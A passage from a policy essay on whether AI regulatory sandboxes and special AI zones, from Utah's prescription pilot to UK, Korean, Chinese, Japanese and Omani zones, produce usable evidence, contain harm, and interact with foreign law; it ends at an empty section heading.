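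Confidentiality makes small tests even less useful, because nobody can pool their results. Under Article 57, an authority writes an exit report on each participant but can publish it only if the company agrees. Companies have a fair reason for wanting this, since a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak. Some firms would stay away if they expected every failure to become public. But a regulator could protect most secrets and still publish the number of uses, errors and complaints. Utah publishes summaries and must report its findings to legislators each year, yet journalists had to obtain some of the most informative figures themselves.

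Regulators may also become too sympathetic to the companies they work with. AESIA supported the Spanish companies through their tests and will help to supervise the market they sell in. At the closing event, a government minister handed out diplomas. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is responsible for fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. State officials say they have no interest in any company's financial success. That is probably true, but a serious injury during a pilot would embarrass the officials who approved it.

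The usual reply is that officials can't regulate a technology they have never seen up close. Utah has also brought in outside evaluators for its new medical pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Its healthcare advisory group includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who had publicly criticised the Doctronic contract as unclear about who is responsible for injuries. Inviting a critic is better evidence of good faith than promising neutrality, although advisers can't stop a pilot.

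The last objection is that customers lose protection so a company can experiment. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen backed the medical board's call for a suspension. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration. The draft bill would at least stop a sandbox agreement from waiving malpractice liability.

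Advocates answer that the existing rules harm people too. The Utah Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental healthcare, and someone who can't get an appointment may stop taking their medication. This is a serious argument for running the test, but it would be a stronger argument for extending the service if the state had measured how many such patients the service reached.

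### Safety, liability and wages

A sandbox suits questions that a regulator can answer by watching one product closely, such as whether an AI's advice is about as good as a professional's, whether it passes difficult cases to a human, and whether a small company can afford the paperwork. Utah has partial answers to the first two, and Spain's sandbox gave officials a chance to learn about the third. The regulator can also stop or adjust a single product quickly, as Utah did when it removed a drug.

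Even good safety results apply only to the version that officials tested. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some of its referrals too cautious. That might help patients, but it would make the earlier error rates out of date. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Mello warned that once an AI product is in use, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

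Sandboxes are less suited to testing liability rules, because serious injuries are rare and lawsuits are slow. Other methods can be quicker. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When the story didn't mention AI, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient. That share rose to 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8 per cent when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The experiment shows how a jury might treat doctors who overrule an AI, which the Doctronic pilot could take years to do. However, reading a short description is not the same as sitting through a trial.

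A sandbox can't show what a technology will do to wages or the distribution of income. If each of the 600 renewals would have taken a doctor ten minutes, the AI would have saved 100 hours over nine months, far too little to affect what any doctor in Utah earns. If software handled most renewals in the state, clinics might hire fewer doctors, or the same doctors might see more patients. Prices might fall, or the savings might go to the software company. These effects depend on how many clinics adopt the software and how they compete, so a larger sample of patients from one company would not reveal them. Similarly, a trial of a few dozen delivery robots in South Korea can show whether they bump into people on the pavement, but not how 100,000 of them would affect couriers' pay.

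## What do zones created for AI test?

A sandbox tests one product at a time, so a government that wants to see how AI affects a whole community needs a place to try it. An AI zone is an area with special rules or faster permits for AI development, data centres or AI use. Most only make it easier to build. Some change where people may use robots or software, and a few proposals would give a city its own law.

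### OpenAI's proposal and the American voters

The best-known American proposal came from OpenAI (2024), the company behind ChatGPT. In its "AI Economic Zones", states and the federal government would speed up permits for data centres and for the solar farms, wind farms and nuclear reactors that power them. A state that subsidised a project could require its developer to give public universities a share of the new computing power. Public universities in Kansas, for example, might use their share for research on AI in farming.

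The university share is the only part of the plan that concerns who benefits from AI. It is also the vaguest part, and it cannot be tested until someone sets its size and duration. OpenAI's *AI in America*, published two months later, called for "meaningful amounts of compute" without giving a percentage. Goetzel's analysis for Harvard's Kennedy School treats the zones as a bargain in which the company gets faster approvals and local universities get a share still to be determined.

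OpenAI did not intend the zones to test different rules for AI itself. *AI in America* argues that rules for AI should apply nationwide and criticizes a growing patchwork of state laws. It welcomes states as "laboratories for democracy", but mainly for using AI in schools, healthcare and government offices.

The federal government later acted on the part about permits. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to approve large data centres faster, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites to host them.

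A completed data centre employs few people. Goetzel cites estimates from 2017 that a typical large one supports 1,688 local jobs during the 18 to 24 months of construction and 157 a year afterwards. Today's data centres are much larger, so the numbers will have changed, but the drop after construction probably remains steep. A zone could therefore appear to support ten times as many jobs if it is evaluated in its second year rather than its fifth.

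On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents of the data centres cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

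Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results don't represent the whole country. The results do reveal a drawback that a zone's own figures could omit. If a zone builds faster because neighbours have fewer chances to object, its officials will record the months saved but not the objections neighbours would otherwise have raised.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

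Britain had named five AI Growth Zones by the time of a 2026 government review, according to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report*. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) offers faster connections to the electricity grid, cheaper power in some locations, easier planning approval and a government unit to help investors. Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026, published that document. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said developers would also be able to build their own high-voltage equipment. It forecast 3,450 local jobs from a zone in North Wales.

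None of this changes what anyone may do with AI. The zones could still show how much sooner a data centre opens when the state removes obstacles to building it. Planning data released under freedom-of-information law suggest that the zones have yet to speed up planning activity, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. The property-data firm Search Acumen told the magazine that planning records are too fragmented to track projects properly and called for standard digital ones. Without them, it will be hard to measure how much time the zones save.

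The zone in North East England shows how a government can credit a zone with projects that were coming anyway. Ministers announced it in September 2025 and said it could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that when the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked about that figure, it found that the figure was an official estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that no company had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the announcement, and no more were planned. EuropeanPowell is a blogger who advised on the group's report, so this is a critic's account, but the dates are easy to check. The zone may still help those ten projects get power sooner.

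Even a real gain in speed could mislead the government if it comes from jumping a queue. Suppose ten data centres are waiting for grid connections and the network can connect two a year. The first two wait one year, the last two wait five, and the average is three. The government then puts the last two in a zone and moves them to the front. They now wait one year, and each of the other eight waits a year longer than before:

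average wait = (2 × 1 + 8 × 3.5) ÷ 10 = 3 years

A comparison of projects inside and outside the zone would show a saving of two and a half years, even though the average wait has not changed. If every data centre in the country had priority, none would be connected ahead of the others. Letting developers build their own high-voltage equipment, by contrast, could increase the number of connections made each year.

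*Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) reports that local opposition is growing in Britain as well. Spotlight on Corruption's report deals mainly with access to ministers. Between July 2024 and June 2026, businesses made up 79.3 per cent of the organisations in ministerial meetings on data centres. Some imbalance is natural, since companies know what delays them. But officials who mostly meet developers are likely to measure what developers care about, such as time to connection, and may never ask for a record of neighbours' bills.

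### South Korea's stalled law

In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung announced three "megaprojects" outside the Seoul region, for semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI" such as robots. Samsung and SK hynix pledged 800 trillion won, nearly US$600 billion, for the chip plants alone. In August, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, a senior presidential official said the government would pass a law within the year to designate special zones for these investments. Lee told officials to "move with the speed of lightning" and to clear a military airport in Gwangju by 2028 to make room for the chip plants (The Korea Times, *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects*, 2026).

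The resulting bill would let several local governments form one economic zone. It contains about 320 regulatory exemptions, according to 권 (2026), in *재계, 초광역특구 규제완화 환영…"신속한 입법 필요"*, a report on the Korean news site iNews24. These include denser building, shorter environmental reviews and reserved housing for employees. The government also wants to handle permits, land compensation and design for chip estates at the same time, so that creating an estate takes five years or less instead of over ten. Unlike priority in a queue, this could save time in every region at once. The risk is that the state pays for land before anyone knows whether the design will be approved.

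The dispute is about working conditions. Under one version of the bill, managers and research staff whose income is in the national top 3 per cent could agree in writing to work more than the legal maximum of 52 hours a week. Employers could also keep workers on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two, but would have to compensate those who did not then get a permanent job. *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* (Jung, 2026) reports that the ruling party promised a second version without the exemptions. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has over a million members, called the bill a threat to workers, the environment, schools and healthcare.

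Six business associations replied that the exemptions were essential for competing with other countries. They promised fair pay and measures to protect employees' health, according to 박's *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감"* (2026). By 9 November, another member of the ruling party had proposed a further bill, according to The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026). Two weeks later, four bills were stuck in the National Assembly, according to Lim's *Why labor disputes are stalling Korea's regional industrial ambitions* (2026). The government had hoped to designate the first zones in the first half of 2027.

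The exemption on hours is one of the few proposals in any AI zone that would change people's working lives. It would lengthen the working week, whereas advocates of sharing the gains from automation usually want to test a shorter one. The exemption could produce useful evidence, because researchers with incomes just above the 3 per cent line should resemble those just below it, but only those above it could agree to waive the limit on hours. However, firms might raise some salaries to get employees over the line, and those who agreed to longer hours would differ from those who refused.

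Other parts of the law would be much harder to evaluate. Companies could pick the exemptions they wanted from the list and apply for others not on it, so two factories in the same zone might operate under different rules that each chose for its own reasons. Próspera creates the same problem by letting companies choose their regulations.

The plan may eventually cover the use of AI too, since the government also wants to ease rules on self-driving vehicles and help companies test robots. But Koreans will learn little about living with AI from the chip plants and data centres. A data centre in Gwangju can serve users in Seoul or São Paulo, while the people next door use AI much as everyone else does. To them, the data centre is a large industrial building that needs power, water and land. Their reactions are good evidence about where to put such buildings, but nearly irrelevant to whether software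 should prescribe medicine.

### China's pilot zones

China's Ministry of Science and Technology started naming AI pilot zones in 2019, beginning with Beijing. By the end of 2021 it had named 18, made up of 17 cities and Deqing, a county near Hangzhou. The ministry asked them to demonstrate uses of AI, try out policies, study social effects and build infrastructure. Each place wrote its own plan, so the zones share no single rule. They differ in what they offer companies, from public data to research money.

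The selection was openly biased toward rich places. Chinese ministries often favor them for trials, but here the official guidelines required applicants to show strong research institutions and an established industrial base. This is a sensible way to develop an industry, but it makes the results of little use for predicting what would happen in a poor inland city with no AI companies.

Economists have treated the zones as a natural experiment. A typical study compares pilot cities with cities that never joined, using difference-in-differences, the method Alder and colleagues used for China's older zones. Some studies compare listed companies in the same way. The outcomes include patents, productivity and how often a company's annual report uses AI-related words. This last measure is especially weak because a company in an AI pilot zone has good reason to mention AI whether or not it uses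 any.

The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison group. Suppose AI patents grow by 90 per cent in pilot cities and by 40 per cent elsewhere. The study's estimate of the zones' effect would be the difference, 50 percentage points. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and set off a boom that helped cities with many AI engineers much more than others. If patents in the pilot cities would have grown by 75 per cent without the zones, the zones added only 15 percentage points.

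The usual check for similar trends before the policy began would not reveal the problem, because the boom came afterwards. Matching cities in the programme with similar cities outside it would not help much either, because China has no city comparable to Beijing that stayed out.

A second programme makes the results even harder to interpret. China's industry ministry began creating its own zones for applying AI in 2019, and by 2022 it had chosen 11, nearly all in cities that were also pilot zones. A study that ignores this overlap will attribute the effects of both programmes to one of them.

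Comparing the cities that joined in 2019 with those that joined in 2021 would be fairer, since the ministry eventually judged both groups suitable. But the sample would be very small, and the comparison could cover only about two years before the later group joined. Even a reliable result would measure the overall effect of being an AI pilot zone, including any money and attention that came with it, so a city could not use it to decide whether to open its health data to companies.

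### Experiments on an "intelligent society"

In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China and seven other government bodies named 92 bases for experiments in "intelligent society governance". Ten cover a whole district or city, and 82 specialise in a field such as schools, elderly care or neighbourhood administration. Their purpose is to observe how AI affects people over long periods, which makes the programme unusually relevant to how a society should live with AI.

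In principle such a base could measure how AI affects the people who live with it, which a data centre zone can't. A district might give half its schools an AI tutor and compare pupils' results, friendships and sleep between the two groups over five years. A care home could record whether a monitoring system prevents falls and whether residents see fewer visitors once it is installed.

The 92 bases study the right subject, but people outside the programme have little evidence to draw on. No overall evaluation of the bases appears to be public, and it is hard to connect any national rule on AI to their results. The institutions that run the technology often help to study it, and they applied to take part. A school that lobbied to become a base, for example, is unlikely to report that its AI tutor made pupils lonelier.

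### Robots on Japanese pavements

Japan's robot zones are much narrower and produced clearer answers. Since 2003, local governments have been able to apply for an exemption from a specific national rule. Fukuoka received one that year to let developers test robots on public streets, which traffic law had made difficult. Researchers soon had a two-legged robot walking there.

In 2011 the city of Tsukuba began a similar trial of Segways and other small personal vehicles on its pavements, with precautions such as safety staff. National law classed these machines as motor vehicles, so nobody could otherwise ride them on pavements. In 2015 the government made the exemption available across Japan, though still only for trials and subject to conditions. In 2023 a broader change to traffic law let remotely controlled delivery robots use pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour.

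Unlike most zones, the Japanese scheme has a government committee that reviews each exemption and decides whether to extend it to the whole country, keep it local or end it. The committee normally extends an exemption nationwide if it has caused no particular problem. This required decision makes it hard for a zone to keep an exemption for decades simply because nobody reconsidered it.

This is a low standard of proof. The committee learns that nothing went badly wrong at a few sites, usually with staff watching. It doesn't learn how many people would trip over robots if thousands of them were on the pavements. Tsukuba is also a planned science city with wide pavements and many researchers among its residents. The standard is probably good enough for a slow machine that weighs less than most motorcycles, but it would be too low for software that gives medical advice, where a mistake may take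 months to appear.

Toyota's Woven City, near Mount Fuji, is a test town built on the site of one of the company's former factories, with separate streets for automated vehicles. The first residents moved in during September 2025. Toyota planned for a few hundred people in the first phase, starting mainly with its own employees and their families. The company can test whether a delivery robot reaches the right door, but the town would be a poor place to learn how the public feels about the robot, because the residents chose to live in an experiment and many of them work for Toyota.

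### Districts open to driverless taxis

Cities have more experience with driverless taxis than with any other AI in public spaces. Beijing created a demonstration zone in its Yizhuang district in 2020, and in 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing let the technology company Baidu charge for rides in certain districts with no staff in the car. The zones changed the requirement for a human driver. Companies reported distances driven, accidents and the number of times a person had to take over.

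Shenzhen used its power as a special economic zone not only to permit automated vehicles but also to set rules for who pays after a crash. Under its 2022 regulation, if there is a driver, the driver is liable for a crash that is the vehicle's fault. If a fully automated car has no driver, its owner or manager must compensate the victim, and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Advocates hope a charter city would write this kind of local rule about who bears the loss when AI makes a mistake.

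The Shenzhen rule helps victims because they can get compensation without proving a fault in the software. It is unclear whether the rule makes companies more careful, because serious crashes are rare and a taxi firm that both builds and owns its cars would bear most of the cost under almost any rule. Beijing and Wuhan introduced their own regulations on automated vehicles in 2025, which shows that cities will legislate without waiting for a national law, but not that Shenzhen's rule had worked.

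The best accident figures come from the United States. Researchers at Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, compared 56.7 million miles of its trips in four cities with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the sample is large and the difference is too big to be explained by careful choice of streets alone.

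The study measured a vehicle, though, not the rule that allowed it on the road. An assessment of California's rule also has to include Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors that received permits too. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the state suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. On that evidence, the state admitted at least one operator it soon wanted to remove, and it was able to remove that operator quickly.

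Wuhan came close to testing how driverless taxis affect jobs. By 2024 Baidu had over 400 of them there, many charging much less than a human driver, and taxi drivers complained publicly that they were losing fares. Researchers could have compared drivers' earnings in districts with and without the cars. Even then the result would have been provisional, since a few hundred cars among tens of thousands of taxis and ride-hailing vehicles cannot show what happens when most of them are driverless. Drivers could also have moved to other districts and lowered earnings there, so the comparison would have understated the loss.

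### Freedom Cities

During his 2023 campaign, Donald Trump proposed a contest to build up to ten "Freedom Cities" on federal land. After his election, a coalition with links to Próspera lobbied for a law to create them. Its supporters want companies in these cities to be able to test new drugs, build small nuclear reactors and try out other technologies without the usual federal approvals. They have suggested several ways to create the cities, including an act of Congress, agreements between states and an executive order.

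Neither Congress nor the president appears to have created a Freedom City. An executive order alone would not achieve much of what supporters want. A president can direct agencies to sell or lease some land and to speed up their decisions, but cannot cancel the laws on medicines or nuclear safety in a chosen place. State law continues to apply on most federal land. A city with substantially different rules would need approval from Congress and probably from the surrounding state.

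Supporters have a fair point that some federal approvals are slow and that the United States is large enough to try alternatives in one place. A Freedom City might be a good test of whether a small reactor can be built in three years under simpler rules. It would be a weaker test of medical rules, for the same reasons that Próspera's clinics are. The proposals rarely specify what result would lead the government to close a city or copy it.

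### Oman's AI Special Zone

Freedom Cities still lack legal autonomy. Oman's AI zone has a royal decree behind it, but the decree uses the word "artificial" only in the zone's name. *Royal Decree 50/2026 Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Special Zone* (decree.om, 2026) has four articles, which create the zone in Muscat, provide for a manager, grant projects the benefits of the existing law on economic zones, and set the date the decree takes effect.

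Six months earlier, *Royal Decree 88/2025 Establishing the Special Economic Zone in Rawdah* (decree.om, 2025) had created an ordinary zone in almost the same words. The main difference is that the AI zone's authority must consult the technology ministry when it appoints the manager.

The existing law determines what the zone can do. Article 2 of *Royal Decree 38/2025 Issuing the Law of Special Economic Zones* (2025), from OPAZ, the public authority for the zones, applies all of Oman's laws inside a zone except where the zones law or the zone's founding decree makes an exception. The exceptions are generous to investors. Foreigners can own all of a company, and most companies pay no income tax for ten years, which the government can extend to thirty for special activities. If officials don't decide on a foreign employee's work permit within five working days, the company gets it automatically.

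None of those exceptions concerns who pays for an AI agent's mistake or what a machine may do without a human. Article 26 lets the Council of Ministers give a strategic project further advantages that appear in no other law. But the article covers incentives and facilities for one enterprise, so it would be a doubtful basis for an unusual AI trial that suspended the rights of the enterprise's customers. The zone also has no courts of its own, unlike the DIFC in Dubai.

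The site beside Muscat's airport covers 104,000 square metres, according to Oman Observer's *Strategic airport location for Oman’s AI Special Zone*. That is just over 10 hectares, about a hundredth of the minimum the Charter Cities Institute recommends for a charter city. The zone is intended to attract US$275 million in three phases, and its private developer expects to start building in the last quarter of 2027 (Oman Observer (2026)). The developer has described the zone's appeal in terms of tax and customs exemptions and rights to use land (another Oman Observer (2026) article), which accurately reflects the law.

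Oman still has time to plan an evaluation of its AI zone. OPAZ issued the law's detailed regulations in September 2026 (Gulam 2026, *OPAZ issues executive regulations for special economic and free zones law*), about five months after the law's deadline. OPAZ and the technology ministry are also preparing performance indicators for the zone. The law requires an annual evaluation of free zones, but the chapter containing that requirement doesn't cover special economic zones, including the AI zone. Unless the indicators go beyond investment and jobs, Oman will learn only whether a tax break can attract companies to the zone.

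### Personhood, automation taxes and dividends

Actual zones test almost none of the boldest ideas for an AI economy. No AI zone is known to recognise an AI system as a legal person, able to own property and be sued in its own name. Among American states, Wyoming began letting people register companies partly managed by software in 2021, although the legal person is the company, not the software. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against giving AI legal personhood. Utah still has one of the most permissive AI sandboxes in the country and lets software renew prescriptions.

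A zone could test one part of legal personhood safely enough by requiring an AI agent to have its own insured fund, from which victims could claim. But an owner could put US$10,000 in the fund, let the agent cause US$1 million of damage and owe nothing more. A trial would have to keep the owner liable for the rest, and the agent's separate legal status would then add little for the victim.

No zone seems to have tried a tax on automation either. In the late 2010s, South Korea cut a tax break for investment in automated equipment, a change newspapers called a robot tax, but the cut applied to the whole country. The AI zones mostly lower taxes instead, and Oman's offers up to thirty years without income tax to the kind of company that would pay an automation tax. Governments create these zones to attract AI companies, so they have little reason to test how much tax those companies would bear.

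Payments to residents have better precedents outside AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and the Korean island county of Sinan has shared income from solar farms with residents since 2021. A zone could do the same with rent from data centres. Britain has come closest by letting councils keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, from their AI Growth Zones for 25 years (CMS). If a data centre brought in an extra £10 million a year in a district of 200,000 people, the council would have £50 more per resident to spend. The money would go to the council rather than directly to residents, but researchers could measure whether residents who see better services object less to the data centre.

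The table sets out what each zone changes and what anyone has measured.

| Zone | Rules varied | Outcomes measured | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI Economic Zones | Permits; perhaps a university share of computing power | None; still a proposal | None |
| UK AI Growth Zones | Grid priority, power prices, planning, local tax revenue | Planning activity, promised investment and jobs | Partial, by campaigners and journalists |
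| South Korea's planned zones | Permits, land use, taxes; perhaps working hours | None; bills stalled in November 2026 | None |
| Oman's AI Special Zone | Tax, customs, foreign ownership, land | None; indicators in preparation | None |
| China's AI pilot zones | A different mixture in each place | Patents, productivity, mentions of AI | Academic studies with weak comparison groups |
| China's experiment bases | Use of AI in schools, care and local services | Social effects, in principle | No overall evaluation known |
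| Japan's robot zones | Use of streets and pavements by robots and small vehicles | Mainly whether problems occurred | Review by a government committee |
| Driverless taxi districts | Need for a driver; in Shenzhen, liability for crashes | Distances, accidents, human interventions | Mixed; some of the best data come from the companies |
| Freedom Cities | Possibly drug, nuclear and other federal rules | None; no city created | None |

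## Can a zone contain the harm its experiments cause?

Trying a rule in a small area is attractive partly because a failure should do only limited damage. A zone can contain some of the harm AI can cause, but other kinds easily cross its boundary.

### Harm that stays and harm that spreads

If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist in a trial district, the injury happens where local officials can investigate it and suspend the taxis. If a clinic's AI misses a tumour in a patient who agreed to rely on it, the patient bears most of the harm, though a medical tourist may learn of the mistake only after going home.

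An AI model is a computer file. If a developer in a zone guards it poorly, a thief can copy it and run it in any country with suitable computers, and closing the developer's office will not get the copy back. A program that breaks into computer networks can attack a hospital on another continent as easily as one nearby. Software sold abroad can harm customers there. If a company in the zone uses AI to keep accounts for firms in another region, bookkeepers there may lose their jobs without any change in the zone's unemployment figures.

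Some victims of local harm, such as the cyclist and the villagers beside Próspera, never agreed to the risk either. But people near a trial can at least complain to the government that allowed it, while people in other countries mostly can't.

A host government can keep some harm local by limiting whom firms may serve. An AI doctor that treats only patients who visit a clinic in the zone is a local experiment, but it becomes an international one if anyone with a phone can use it. A similar limit would protect the distant bookkeepers but would not stop thieves or hackers.

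### Who bears the risk of a lax rule

Suppose a zone lets the developer of a very capable model skip security measures that cost US$2 million a year. Without them, the yearly chance that criminals steal the model and use it to do US$10 billion of damage worldwide rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. The extra expected damage is

US$10 billion × (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) = US$5 million a year

The developer saves US$2 million, so the world loses a net US$3 million a year. But if the damage falls evenly on the world's 8 billion people, a zone with 100,000 residents bears about US$60 of it. Officials who counted only local gains and losses would think the rule an obvious success.

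Even if every resident chose to live under the zone's rules, as Romer wanted, nearly all the risk from the stolen model falls on people outside the zone, who made no such choice. They can't escape that risk by moving, because the model could harm them anywhere.

Advocates can fairly reply that a zone adds little risk if it only permits new uses of a model that companies already sell everywhere. Letting such a model renew prescriptions in one town, for example, does not make the model easier to steal. The objection is strongest when the zone relaxes rules on how developers build, guard or release models more capable than those already available. The zone's small size then offers no protection, because one careless developer is enough to cause harm outside it.

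### What years without an accident can show

A host government might allow such a trial and watch for accidents. The calculation that limited what Utah could learn from 600 prescription renewals applies here too. Suppose each year of a trial in one zone carries the same probability p of a serious accident, and the years are independent, so an accident in one makes an accident in another neither more nor less likely. The probability of n years without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest risk compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

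(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This approximation is called the rule of three. For 30 clean years, such as three zones running for ten years each, it gives a yearly risk of up to 10 per cent (the exact figure is 9.5 per cent). At 10 per cent, a zone would more likely than not have a serious accident within seven years. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean years across all the zones. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more flexible formula that allows other levels of confidence. At 99 per cent confidence, 30 clean years are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 14 per cent.

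These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a drug side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is. A record without accidents hardly distinguishes a small risk from a much smaller one. The chance of thirty years without an accident is 74 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 in 100, and 99.7 per cent if it is 1 in 10,000.

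Real trials would provide even weaker evidence. Zones that use the same model share its flaws, so their safe years are not independent pieces of evidence. Developers also replace their models often, and a safe year with one model is weak evidence about the next. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, anyone looked for it. A thief might keep a stolen model for years before using it, so officials could record the year of the theft as safe.

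### Competition between rules

Critics argue that zones invite regulatory arbitrage and so lower standards elsewhere. If a zone drops an expensive safety rule and developers move there, a neighbouring country may drop its own rule to win them back. Developers can also influence governments just by threatening to move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from OpenAI that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. In response, the paper points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, and that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. China's example shows that a country can compete in AI without dropping its rules, but few small zones have a market large enough to keep developers from leaving.

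The opposing argument is that competition can raise standards. A place with lax rules attracts careless firms, and customers and banks may then avoid every firm registered there. Firms might pay to register in a zone with strict rules because of the reputation it gives them.

Ship registries have provided evidence on both arguments for decades. Every merchant ship flies the flag of a country, whose law governs the ship's safety, working conditions and pollution. Some countries sell their flags, which critics call "flags of convenience", to foreign owners with no real connection to the country. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) reports that these flags' share of the world's container-ship tonnage, on a broad definition, rose from 19.6 per cent in 1980 to 82.3 per cent in 2019. Owners were more likely to adopt a flag of convenience when freight rates were low, which suggests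 that they wanted to cut costs. As ships aged, they also tended to move to the flags of countries that had ratified fewer international conventions.

The clearest case of a country selling lax rules is the registration of ships bound for scrap. Owners often sell an old ship to a middleman, who registers it under a new flag for its last voyage, to a beach in South Asia, where workers break it up in dangerous and polluting conditions. Palau, with fewer than 20,000 people, supplied 59.5 per cent of these flags in 2019.

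*Flag states and safety* (2002) found that flags of convenience had higher casualty rates overall than other registries from 1997 to 1999. They varied widely, though, and the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to have poor safety records.

Some of the largest ship registries now do fairly well. Under an agreement called the Paris MoU, 27 countries inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those with serious defects. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama on its "white list" of good performers. From 2023 to 2025, 3.2 per cent of inspections of Marshall Islands ships ended in detention, compared with 4.4 per cent for Liberia, 5.9 per cent for Panama and 32 per cent for Cameroon. The method used to compile the list rather favours Panama. South Korea had a lower rate, 4.1 per cent, but is on the grey list because a flag with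 few inspections needs a better record to qualify for the white list.

Panama had itself been on the grey list for several years. It removed substandard ships under pressure from competitors and critics, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”*. Competition can evidently raise standards, but port inspectors helped. The shipowners' association ICS credits them and international audits of flag states with much of the improvement in open registries. A bad flag costs an owner money if it leads to more inspections and delays. The Paris MoU (2026) also reported 19 bans on ships in 2025.

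Standards remain low among owners who don't need those ports. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* describes old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil and switch flags to avoid scrutiny. Some use registries that don't legally exist. About 90 per cent of tankers with such fraudulent flags are under Western sanctions, according to an estimate in The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*.

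The shipping evidence suggests that competition raises standards when outsiders can inspect a product and refuse to let it in. A company that wants to sell AI to European hospitals is in roughly the same position as a shipowner who needs to use the port of Rotterdam. Competition between zones would do little to reduce the risk from criminals with stolen models, because they don't need to pass an inspection.

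### Foreign law inside a zone

A host state can exempt a zone only from its own laws. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act extends the Act to foreign companies that supply or use an AI system when its output is used in the EU. A company in Próspera that ranked job applicants for a German employer would therefore be covered, although most duties for such high-risk systems start in December 2027. The Act also covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The rules for those models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

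The Act's exact reach is uncertain. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that the Act's introductory text refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 uses only the word "used". The difference could determine whether the Act applies to a company whose customer forwards an AI-written report to Paris without the company's knowledge.

The Act has a larger gap for models that never go on sale in Europe. It excludes research, development and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer could train a dangerous model in a zone, never offer it to Europeans and stay outside the Act, even if thieves later used the model against a European hospital. The EU would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no customers or property in Europe.

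American law affects zones through their supply of chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count together. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in a free zone, because the rule goes by where the parent company has its headquarters. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, where the Johor zone lies, and to Singapore, its partner in the zone, with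 an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

The US export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions (BIS, 2026). It restricts who may use the chips but sets no safety standard for how they are used, so an American developer could still run a reckless experiment in the same data centre. The rule also abolished a separate export-control category for the contents of AI models, which the government had created in January 2025 and then declined to enforce. Laws from outside a zone therefore limit its access to customers and chips much more than they limit the danger of a model built there.

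### Insurance, bonds and limits on computing power

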